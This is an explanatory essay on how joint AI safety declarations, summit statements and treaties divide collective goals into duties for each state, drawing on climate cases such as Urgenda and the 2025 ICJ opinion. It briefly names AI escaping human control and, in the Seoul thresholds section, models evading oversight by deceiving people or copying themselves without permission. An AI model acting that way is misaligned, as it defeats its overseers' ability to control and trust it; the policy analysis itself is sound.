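# How Collective International Commitments on AI Safety Are Divided into Obligations for Each Party

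## Who makes promises about AI safety, and why they are made jointly

Since 2023, governments have signed joint declarations on the safety of advanced AI at a series of international summits, companies have published pledges alongside them, and researchers have drafted treaties that no state has yet adopted. Most of these texts set a collective goal, which is an outcome that several parties promise to reach together without specifying what each must contribute. A per-party obligation specifies who must do what, so that others can attribute a breach to a particular party. Turning collective goals into per-party obligations is an old problem in international law and climate diplomacy that has only recently arisen for AI.

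### Frontier AI and who builds it

The promises mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, while a narrow model might only read X-rays. Developers create a general-purpose model through training, an automated process that adjusts billions or even trillions of internal numbers until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, not the number per second. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

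Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times as much, to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, they would need about two billion years to do as many as xAI used to train Grok 4.

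These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI labels the one for Grok 4 speculative. Outsiders can calculate a model's training compute if the developer discloses the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran. Otherwise, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute is also only a proxy for capability, because better algorithms and data get more out of the same number of operations each year. The frontier therefore moves, and one working definition, used in Epoch AI's database, counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it was released. By mid-2025 the organisation had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-4, so models of that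 size were no longer unusual.

Very few places produce frontier models. In data running to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models behind by an average of seven months (range: four to fourteen). Computing power is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 went to the United States and about 10%, including Chinese-made chips, went to China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

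The dangers of frontier AI are not confined to the countries that develop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) lists large-scale cyberattacks, new biological weapons, wars that start because AI has upset military deterrence, and AI systems that escape human control altogether. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers loss of control likely on the present course, though many experts put the odds much lower. Whatever the odds of that, a pathogen designed with an American or Chinese model would not stop at either country's border. Most states therefore share the risk but have no frontier developer of their own to restrain.

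### Private costs and shared benefits

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the standard economic argument against leaving each country or company to look after its own safety. A company that holds back a model, or spends months testing it, bears the whole cost, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lower chance of disaster. Because each actor can benefit from others' safety efforts, each is tempted to contribute too little, and the total falls short of what all of them would want. Economists call this free-riding, and the wider situation a collective-action problem.

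An example with two parties, A and B, which could be states or companies, shows the trap. A party that restrains itself loses 6, in revenue or in its lead, but its restraint makes both parties safer, which is worth 4 to each. If both restrain themselves, each gains 8 and loses 6, for a net gain of 2. If only A does, A gains 4 and loses 6, for a net loss of 2, while B gains 4 and loses nothing.

| | B restrains itself | B does not |
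|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A does not** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by not restraining itself, whether B restrains itself (4 against 2) or not (0 against −2). B faces the same comparison. If both reason correctly, neither restrains itself and each gets 0, although both would prefer the top left cell, where both restrain themselves and each gets 2.

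The same trap arises with other values. Suppose a party that exercises restraint loses c, and its restraint gives each of the n parties a benefit of b. The group gains from this restraint if nb is greater than c, but no party will exercise it alone if c is greater than b. With 20 parties, a loss of 6 and a benefit of 1 each, one party's restraint would bring the group a total benefit of 20 for a loss of 6, but no party would move first.

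Scher and colleagues say that developers who worry about catastrophe but race anyway are "stuck in a collective action problem". They cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That fits Epoch's average lag of seven months, though Epoch's figure reflects a leader that keeps advancing and releasing products, and followers might advance more slowly if the leader stopped. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States and China together, without enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years before the next contender arrived.

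A very large actor, however, may gain so much from safety that b exceeds c for it alone, and it will then act whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that the great powers might set and enforce safety standards out of self-interest in this way, but add that uncoordinated moves of this kind could also intensify the race. Some safety work is also worth doing for the developer's own benefit, since a more reliable model is usually more useful. The table also assumes that one party's restraint does some good even when the other continues; where only joint restraint helps, the incentives are different. The problem remains, though, for safety measures that require a party to give up a lead or a product that a rival will not give up.

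A joint promise offers a way out because each party can offer its own restraint in exchange for the other's. But the promise has to change the payoffs. Suppose a party that breaks it loses 3, through sanctions or a damaged reputation. If B keeps the promise, A now gets 2 by keeping it and 4 − 3 = 1 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets −2 by keeping it and 0 − 3 = −3 by breaking it. Restraint is now the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above c − b, which is 2 here. But others can penalize A only if they can tell that A in particular has failed to do what it promised.

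### Treaties, declarations, statements and pledges

The consequences of a breach depend partly on the kind of text. A treaty creates legal duties. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a treaty must be in writing, be governed by international law, and be made by states or international organisations that have the power to make treaties and intend to create legal rights and duties. A text's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. Governments often use the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations and not taking on duties, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, which can be difficult to establish.

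Signing a treaty does not always make a state a party to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. States usually consent by ratification, which means formally confirming their signature, typically after the legislature has approved the text and passed any laws needed to carry it out. Some treaties require only a signature. Where ratification is required, a state that has signed but not yet ratified is not bound by the treaty's terms. Its only duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. A treaty may also need a set number of ratifications before it takes effect for anyone. Writers on AI often use "party" more loosely to mean anyone who has joined in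 a promise, including a company.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds in law | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, sometimes international organisations | Each party, once the treaty is in force for it | The other parties can demand performance and, if the breach is serious, suspend or end the treaty |
| Political declaration | Governments | Nobody, unless they intended otherwise | Criticism and loss of trust |
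| Summit statement | Participants in a meeting, sometimes companies as well as governments | Normally nobody | Criticism, perhaps at the next meeting |
| Company pledge | One or more companies | Nobody under treaty law; the company itself if domestic law or a contract covers the promise | Bad publicity; action by a court or regulator only where domestic law gives grounds for it |

Political declarations and summit statements differ more in how they are used than in their legal status. Governments write a declaration to set out principles they expect to last for some time, while a summit statement records what the people at a particular meeting could agree on. One text can do both. A text that is not legally binding can still have legal effects. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights did not bind states when they adopted it in 1948, but some of its provisions reflected or later became part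 of customary law, the rules that states come to treat as binding through long practice.

Under the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a treaty includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The convention provides three remedies, each of which requires an identifiable offender. The other parties can agree unanimously to suspend or end the treaty, either with the offender alone or among all parties. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", any other party can suspend its own performance without waiting for the rest. A treaty limiting AI development could well fall into this last class, since one state's secret training run would change the situation for every party.

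A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so an AI treaty ratified by 150 countries would place no duty on the United States or China if those two stayed out. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states, so the companies that train frontier models cannot become parties to such a treaty. Their governments have to take on the duty and then impose it on them through domestic law. If a government fails to pass that law, it cannot cite its domestic law to the other parties as a justification for breaking the treaty.

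### Restraint, work and money

Whatever the instrument, parties that want a safer outcome have three different things to divide among themselves: restraint, work and money.

Restraint means not doing something, such as training a model above a certain size or releasing one that has failed a test. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit; the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model. Although the rule is the same for every state, a country where nobody could afford such a run would give up nothing today, while the United States would close off the main business of several of its most valuable companies.

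Positive work means doing something, such as testing models, researching how to control them, or reporting on what developers are building. In the same draft, states would have to locate the AI chips already on their territory, keep track of new ones and give inspectors access to the buildings that house them, so most of the work would fall to the states with the most chips. Research is different because one laboratory's method for testing a model can serve everyone, so who does the work matters less than whether it gets done. Sharing the results can be hard because, as Blomquist and colleagues observe, some safety research also makes AI more capable, and a government may not want to help a rival in that way.

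Money pays for inspectors, research, and help to states that would otherwise stay out. Scher and colleagues suggest attracting reluctant countries with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, which someone would have to pay for. Money is the easiest of the three to divide, because the parties can split a sum in any proportions they like. It can also substitute for the other two. A state with nothing to restrain can help pay for another's inspections, or compensate a country that gives up more than its share.

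Parties can promise a joint outcome without settling what each of them owes. Suppose that two states, A and B, promise to carry out ten safety tests between them, and that A completes four and B completes three. They have missed their joint target by three tests. If each owed five, both are in breach. If A owed four and B owed six, only B is. If the text doesn't divide the tests between them, each can say that the other should have done more, and nothing in the text proves either of them wrong. Twenty states with a goal as broad as "safe AI" would have far more to disagree about.

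## When a shared goal creates a duty for each party

### Five things a duty must settle

A and B would have had little to argue about if they had agreed that A would complete four safety tests and B six by 31 December, that a test would count once the tester had published the results, and that each party owed its tests to the other. That wording specifies who must act, what they must do, by when, how others will measure it, and to whom they owe it.

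Each omission lets a party avoid the duty in a different way. If the text doesn't specify who must act, A and B can each say the other was responsible. If it doesn't specify what they must do, almost any activity counts as compliance. Without a date, a party that has done nothing can say it still has time. Without a measure, A and B can both count honestly and reach different totals, for example, if A counts a repeated test twice and B counts it once. If neither party owes the duty to anyone, nobody has standing to demand performance.

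### Conduct, result and diligence

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which is a duty to bring about a stated outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to make a stated kind of effort, whatever the outcome. Suppose a state promises that no company on its territory will train a model above a certain size, and one does. The state has broken its promise, however hard it tried to prevent the training. If it had promised just to do everything it could to prevent such training, it would have broken its promise only if it could have done more.

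The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), in which the UN's main court answered the General Assembly's questions about climate change, uses this distinction throughout. The Court warned against separating the two kinds of duty too sharply. Some duties have features of both, and neither kind is automatically more demanding. For example, a duty to adopt climate policies is an obligation of result, but a state does not fulfil it by passing any policy as a formality, because the policy must be capable of achieving its goal.

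Due diligence is the standard of care courts use to judge an obligation of conduct. According to the Court, it includes making and enforcing suitable rules, seeking out the relevant science, assessing risks in advance, and sometimes notifying and consulting other states. A government that passed a law on AI testing but never hired an inspector would probably fall short. The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm and with the state's capabilities, so a rich state must do more than a poor one. Due diligence also requires states to regulate private companies. If a company causes harm, the state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, and nobody has to show that the company was acting on the state's behalf.

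Duties also differ in who may complain about a breach. Many are owed by one state to another, but some are owed to every state (*erga omnes*, "towards all") or to every other party to a treaty. The Court treated the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate as one of these. A landlocked country could therefore demand that a state whose breach contributes to flooding in Tuvalu stop the breach and compensate Tuvalu, but it could not claim compensation for itself. A duty owed to all states can bind only some of them. If only one country had the chips to train a frontier model, only that country would have a duty to inspect them, but it could owe that duty to all the others.

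### From "together" to "each"

It is tempting to think that a collective goal already contains a duty for each party. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The parties shall together bring about G.
2. G will come about only if their contributions add up to enough.
3. Each party has a part in making up that total.
4. So each party must do its part.

The weak step is 3, which assumes that there is one particular part that belongs to each party. Let x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ be what the n parties contribute, and let T be the total needed. All that G requires is

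x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T

A shared goal sets a single condition on what the parties contribute, and for most goals many divisions of the work meet it. If the goal is ten tests, two states can divide them in 11 ways, including one in which state A does all ten and state B does none. Three states can divide them in 66 ways, and twenty states in just over 20 million. Every one of these divisions achieves the goal, and the goal gives no reason to prefer one over another, so state B can do nothing and still deny that it failed to do its part.

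A shared goal does determine each party's duty if the goal is that nobody does a certain thing. The total must then be zero, and since no party can do less than none of it, each party's amount must be zero too. Under a joint promise to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, every state must refrain from such tests. The ban on large training runs that Scher and colleagues propose works in the same way, although the parties would still have to divide the inspections. A goal such as keeping the risk of an AI catastrophe below some level does not determine each party's duty, because many combinations of restraint and safety work could achieve it.

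If a shared goal sets a total without dividing it among the parties, working out what each party owes requires a further premise. One option is an allocation key, a formula that turns facts such as income or population into shares. Another is an argument that a particular party owes at least a certain amount under any reasonable formula, as Dutch judges argued. A third is a standard of effort, which requires each party to do all it reasonably can. The International Court of Justice relied mainly on this standard. It gives every party a duty without dividing the total, but the parties' efforts may not add up to that total.

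### A national target from a group target: Urgenda

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, found that industrialised countries would have to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 25–40% below 1990 levels by 2020 to keep a 2°C limit on warming within reach. The range applied to those countries as a group. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, asked the courts to apply it to the Netherlands, and won in the district court in 2015 and in the Court of Appeal in 2018. According to *A New Classic in Climate Change Litigation*, the Supreme Court held on 20 December 2019 that the European Convention on Human Rights obliged the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020.

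The government had objected that a range for a group does not establish what any one member must do, which is the gap at step 3. As the Dutch Supreme Court summarises in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Court of Appeal reasoned that income per head in the Netherlands was far above the group's average. The European Union already used income per head to divide its own emission cuts among its members, which gave the Netherlands one of the highest national targets. The Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to assume that what applied to the group applied at least to the Netherlands, and the government had not shown why the country should do less.

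The government's plans helped set the date. It had calculated a 49% cut by 2030 by drawing a straight line to a 95% cut by 2050, and it confirmed in court that the same line implied a 28% cut by 2020. Until 2011 it had aimed for a 30% cut by 2020. It then switched to an EU-wide target of 20% and never gave a scientific reason for the change.

The judges required only the bottom of the range, 25%. The district court held that the government's discretion ruled out a higher figure. The order imposed an obligation of result, leaving the government to choose the measures.

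The government also argued that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world's and the Netherlands could not solve the problem alone. The Court of Appeal agreed with both points but did not accept them as an excuse. Any state could argue the same, and Urgenda had no way to bring every state before a Dutch court. A case note, *‘The “Strongest” Climate Ruling Yet’*, states the principle that each country is responsible for its own share of emissions. This principle establishes who must act, but not how large the cut must be.

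The argument that set the size of the duty works well for a rich country but less well for others. A country with below-average income could have replied that a group range of 25–40% implied less than 25% for it, and the judges would then have needed a formula. Even in the Dutch case, a formula that accounted for the cost of each country's cuts might have given a lower figure, but it was up to the government to make that case, and it didn't. The judges also had a percentage, a baseline year, a deadline, and a series of climate conferences at which governments had repeatedly referred to the range.

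### The International Court of Justice on shared responsibility

The 2025 opinion deals with a harder case, because the Paris Agreement lets each party write its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Some governments told the Court that the content of an NDC was therefore entirely up to them.

The Court disagreed. It accepted that the goal of limiting global warming is addressed to "all parties as a whole", but it used that goal to interpret each party's duties. Every party has an obligation of result to prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC, and has only limited discretion over its content. Each new NDC must be more demanding than the last, reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and be capable of making an adequate contribution to keeping warming to 1.5°C. The standard of due diligence is stringent, so each party must do its utmost, but what this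 means depends on its past emissions, level of development and national circumstances. Each party must also make its best efforts to meet its target, but is not required to achieve it.

The Court also held that the NDCs "when taken together" must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. This requirement applies to the whole set, so if the targets add up to too little, the shortfall does not show which party aimed too low. The Court listed factors that bear on each party's effort but gave them no weights. A judge could use the opinion to find that a rich country with a feeble target had breached its duty, and to order it to adopt a better one, but could not use it to calculate the right target.

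The Court also held that states must co-operate to reach concrete emission targets or a method for determining each state's contribution. They don't have to conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. So although a shared goal does not set each state's share, the law may still oblige states to help work it out.

Some governments also argued that nobody can hold one state responsible for a problem that all states cause. The Court answered that a state is responsible if it fails to do what its obligations require, whether or not anyone can prove that the failure caused harm. Scientists can establish how much each state has emitted, and an injured state can bring a claim against one wrongdoer without pursuing the rest. Compensation is harder to obtain, because the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link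 between the breach and its own loss. The Court would not presume this link, but it also did not accept that the link was impossible to prove.

The opinion is non-binding, as China Daily noted, but the treaties and customary rules it interprets do bind states. A government that rejects the Court's reading will need a more convincing interpretation of those rules.

### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

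Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even without a new treaty. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but the three law professors take it as generally agreed that the risk is above zero. They derive the duty from two existing rules taken together. The first is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. States developed this principle for environmental protection and later applied it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues regard it as a general principle of international law that also covers threats to human survival. The second rule is the requirement under human rights law that states protect life.

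Several of these steps are open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues record much of the disagreement. Some legal authorities confine the precautionary principle to the environment. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the principle still had no authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. Even its supporters disagree about whether it obliges states to act or only justifies action they choose to take. On the weaker reading, a government could cite it to defend restrictions on AI against a trade-law complaint, but nobody could use it to challenge a government that did nothing. Druzin and colleagues also favour making developers prove their products are safe before selling them, but concede that this version of the principle lacks sufficient international support.

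The climate opinion partly supports their case. The Court treated precaution as part of due diligence and agreed with an earlier ruling that a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of risk. But the Court was discussing environmental harm, and it set a stringent standard for climate change because the science was beyond dispute, whereas the risk of extinction from AI is disputed. The standard also rises with the severity of the harm, which would support a stricter standard for extinction, though no international court has yet had to weigh an extreme but disputed danger from AI.

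Suppose that the duty exists. It is still much less definite than the duties in the two climate cases:

| | Dutch court order | Duty to set an NDC | Proposed duty to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | The Netherlands | Each party to the Paris Agreement | Every state |
| **What it must do** | Cut annual emissions by at least 25% from 1990 | Submit a target that reflects its highest possible ambition | Regulate to reduce the risk of extinction |
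| **By when** | End of 2020 | Every five years | No date |
| **How others measure it** | Emissions compared with 1990 | Submission is easy to check; ambition is a matter of judgement | No agreed measure |
| **To whom it owes this** | People in the Netherlands | All other parties | At least the people within its jurisdiction |

One objection is that governments have not agreed on a numerical goal for AI, so a judge who wanted to repeat the Dutch reasoning would have no equivalent of 25–40% to start from. Another is that due diligence leaves a wide choice of means. One government might license frontier developers, another might require them to publish test results, and a third might rely on lawsuits after harm has occurred. Each could claim to be taking reasonable care, and without an accepted standard it would be hard to prove any of them wrong.

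A state that does nothing can still breach a vague duty. If the duty applies, a government that hosts a frontier developer and has never assessed the risk, passed any relevant rule or replied to a neighbour's questions would struggle to show diligence under any interpretation. Governments can also assess risks and consult other states without first agreeing on a number. The argument by Druzin and colleagues is therefore more useful against complete inaction than against weak regulation, but most disputes between governments that take AI seriously would be about whether regulation is strong enough.

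### Goal first or details first

If each party's share does not follow from the goal, negotiators have to decide when to settle the shares. One school holds that they should agree on the goal first. Governments rarely know at the outset what others will concede, so on this view, demanding a complete set of rules beforehand would keep talks from ever starting. In trade talks, for example, countries start from a general wish to trade more and discover each other's limits by bargaining.

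Framework conventions set an objective and some general duties, and leave later agreements to fill in the rest. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 committed its parties to preventing dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding numerical goal. The Kyoto Protocol then added binding national targets, and the Paris Agreement later defined the objective in degrees of warming. Nuclear arms control took a similar course. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union proposed to ban atomic weapons. Both plans failed, but governments still aimed to avoid nuclear war, and they agreed a treaty on nuclear testing in 1963 and one on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968.

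The other school replies that a goal that isn't divided into shares lets every party assume that others will act. Each government gets credit for the promise on the day it signs, but none is assigned the work of keeping it. The dates in both histories support this worry. The first Kyoto targets applied to emissions from 2008, sixteen years after the framework convention. The Court noted that, by the IPCC's count, about 42% of the greenhouse gases people emitted between the start of industrialisation and 2019 were emitted in 1990 or later, so a large part of the damage came while governments were negotiating or carrying out their agreements. Between 1946 and 1968, the number of states with nuclear weapons rose from one to at least five.

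Neither history shows what would have happened if governments had insisted on setting each party's share from the start. They might have agreed sooner, or there might have been no treaty. But delay would probably do more harm with AI. Training compute rose from GPT-4's level to Grok 4's in only 28 months. If sixteen years passed between setting a goal and dividing it into shares, negotiators would be dividing up limits on a technology that had long since changed.

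The kind of goal that comes first also matters. In 2021 members of the World Health Organization decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty before they had agreed on what it should achieve. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, others better surveillance or more secure supply chains, and the resulting text consists largely of general duties. Supporters of the goal-first approach blame this on the lack of a clear aim. They argue that AI is different because it has a clear aim, which is that nobody builds a superintelligent system until it is safe. A ban like this applies to each state without having to be divided. But the condition "until it is safe" still leaves work to divide, since someone has to decide what counts as safe and who does the work of finding out.

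The Urgenda case suggests a middle course. The goal came first there too, but it had a number, a baseline and a date, which judges could use to decide what a government owed when governments had not divided the goal themselves. A first agreement on AI could include a measurable goal, a deadline for dividing it, and a default split that applies if the parties miss the deadline. For instance, A and B could promise ten tests by December and agree that each owes five unless they settle on another split by March, so that neither could escape its duty by prolonging the talks.

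## What AI declarations and treaties ask of each state

No intergovernmental text on AI contains a default split like the one A and B could have used for their ten tests, and most set no definite task to split. Seven texts have shaped AI safety diplomacy since 2023. Five are declarations or statements from summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Another is a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The last is a United Nations resolution that created a scientific panel and a forum for governments.

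### What governments promised, verb by verb

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The United States and China were among them. The governments "resolve" four times to do something jointly, such as intensify their cooperation or support a network of researchers. They "affirm" that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, and they "encourage" all relevant actors to be open about how they will measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The most pointed sentences are therefore about companies, which did not join the declaration. The nearest thing to a duty for each state is an agenda item on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries". It allows approaches to differ with national circumstances, so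 a government that passed no law on frontier AI could say that its circumstances didn't call for one.

In May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, and a day later ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer Ministerial Statement. Both appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024). China attended the summit but is not listed in either document. The leaders "support" the creation of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test advanced models, and "strive" to promote cooperation on research. The ministers say they are "committed" four times, always to innovation, access to AI resources, education or the advance of the technology. On safety they instead use the verbs "recognize", "acknowledge", "plan" and "aim".

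One safety passage points to particular states. The ministers "recognize" a role in setting up frameworks for frontier AI in their own jurisdictions, and an increasing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that companies develop there, if those models could pose severe risks. The role in evaluations therefore falls to the state that hosts the developer, which among the signatories would have meant mainly the United States. But recognizing a role does not commit a government to perform it, and the passage sets no deadline.

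The Paris statement of February 2025 (*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*) shifted the emphasis to access, sustainability and work. On safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

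In 2026, 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Indian government, 2026). In it they "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear. The United States and China both endorsed it. The only other summit text they have both endorsed is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, so the two countries that build nearly all frontier models have not both endorsed a summit text on AI safety since then.

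The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025. The resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and cover only civilian uses of AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It sets more definite tasks than any of the summit texts, but assigns them to the Secretary-General, who had to find candidates for the panel, and to the panel itself, which has to produce a yearly report without prescribing policy. Member states are not obliged to take part.

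| Text | Verbs | Who must act | What they must do | By when | How others measure it | To whom they owe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration (2023)** | "resolve", "affirm", "encourage" | All signatories together | Cooperate on frontier risks | No date | No measure | Nobody, in law |
| **Seoul Declaration (2024)** | "support", "strive", "call for" | All signatories together | Back safety institutes and shared research | No date | No measure | Nobody, in law |
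| **Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)** | "recognize", "plan", "aim" | Mostly all together; host states for outside evaluation | Identify thresholds for severe risk; share test methods | Thresholds before the Paris summit | Whether proposals appear | Nobody, in law |
| **Paris statement (2025)** | "affirm", "note" | All signatories together | Keep addressing some risks | No date | No measure | Nobody, in law |
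| **New Delhi Declaration (2026)** | "take note", "recognize" | Nobody in particular | Nothing definite | No date | No measure | Nobody, in law |
| **Council of Europe convention (2024)** | "shall" | Each party | Adopt measures against AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | First report within two years of joining | Reports to the other parties | The other parties |
| **UN resolution (2025)** | Instructions to UN bodies | The Secretary-General and the panel | Hold yearly meetings; write a yearly report | Fixed meeting dates | Whether they happen | The General Assembly |

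### The thresholds that states planned at Seoul

Of all the promises in the five summit texts, the one on thresholds came closest to passing the test because it included both something to produce and a deadline. The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the point at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. Their two examples were meaningful help to terrorists and other non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

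A threshold would turn such a description into something governments could test. They might agree, for example, that a model is dangerous if a given share of untrained volunteers can use it to complete laboratory steps that normally need an expert. They could then attach duties to that figure, and one government could tell another that a particular model had reached the threshold.

The British government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government, 2024) that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". But the ministers had only planned to collaborate, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. A state could have complied with this wording by sending an official to one workshop and doing nothing more, and nobody was assigned to write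 the first draft of the proposals.

Nine months later, the Paris statement contained no thresholds and no definition of a dangerous capability, and the New Delhi Declaration did not address the subject. In the summer of 2026, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues searched the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, sixteen of which had joined the Ministerial Statement, for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). They found 127 prohibitions that cover general-purpose AI, none of which defines a level of capability at which it takes effect. The EU and South Korea have put training compute thresholds into law, but they did so independently, and compute does not measure severe risk.

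Other plans from Seoul fared better. The final version of the international scientific report on AI safety, which the signatories had looked forward to, came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The safety institutes they wanted to form into a network held their first joint meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, the British government paid for its secretariat, and the institutes had their own staff, but nobody was in charge of the thresholds. This may not fully explain the difference, because agreeing on how much danger is too much is harder than summarising research, and the American government changed three weeks before the Paris summit. But the ministers could easily have named a drafter, which would at least have made clear who was responsible for the late work.

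### What "shall" requires in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, and Schwab and colleagues call it the only binding international treaty on AI. Its duties begin with "Each Party shall", so each party must carry them out. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. The United States signed in September 2024, but its signature alone does not bind it. China took no part in the negotiations.

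Parties must apply the convention to their own public authorities and to companies that act on an authority's behalf. For all other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles and duties directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose, and it must declare which it has chosen. Suppose state A passes a law that holds AI developers to the convention's rules on transparency and oversight, while state B declares that its existing consumer law is enough. Both have met the duty to choose. Another party could object that B's law does too little about the risks, but it would have to show that the law is not an "appropriate" measure.

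The duty to manage risk is an obligation of conduct. Each party must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must be "graduated and differentiated", so they vary with the risk, as in due diligence. A chatbot that suggests recipes would need very little, while a system that ranks asylum claims would need documentation, continued monitoring and probably testing before use. Each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, though it does not have to impose one.

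The convention excludes several activities that matter for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is therefore unclear whether the convention covers a developer that trains a very dangerous model and uses it inside the company. Schwab and colleagues add that the convention mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons, and conclude that the eight jurisdictions in their sample that negotiated or signed it took on no duty specific to general-purpose models. The convention's general duties can still cover these models, which are AI systems, but a party does not have to treat a frontier developer differently from the maker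 of a recruitment tool.

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also have an independent and effective way of overseeing compliance at home. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. No court has automatic jurisdiction, and there are no fines. Never reporting is a clear breach that the other parties will notice, but they will find it much harder to accuse a party that reports weak measures.

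### The American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China made their own arrangement when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, Axios, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's foreign ministry calls the same forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

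Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. This identifies who would warn whom, but as EconoTimes noted, the public statements do not specify which incidents qualify, who staffs the warning channel, or what either government should do after an alert. They also do not clearly oblige either government to use the channel.

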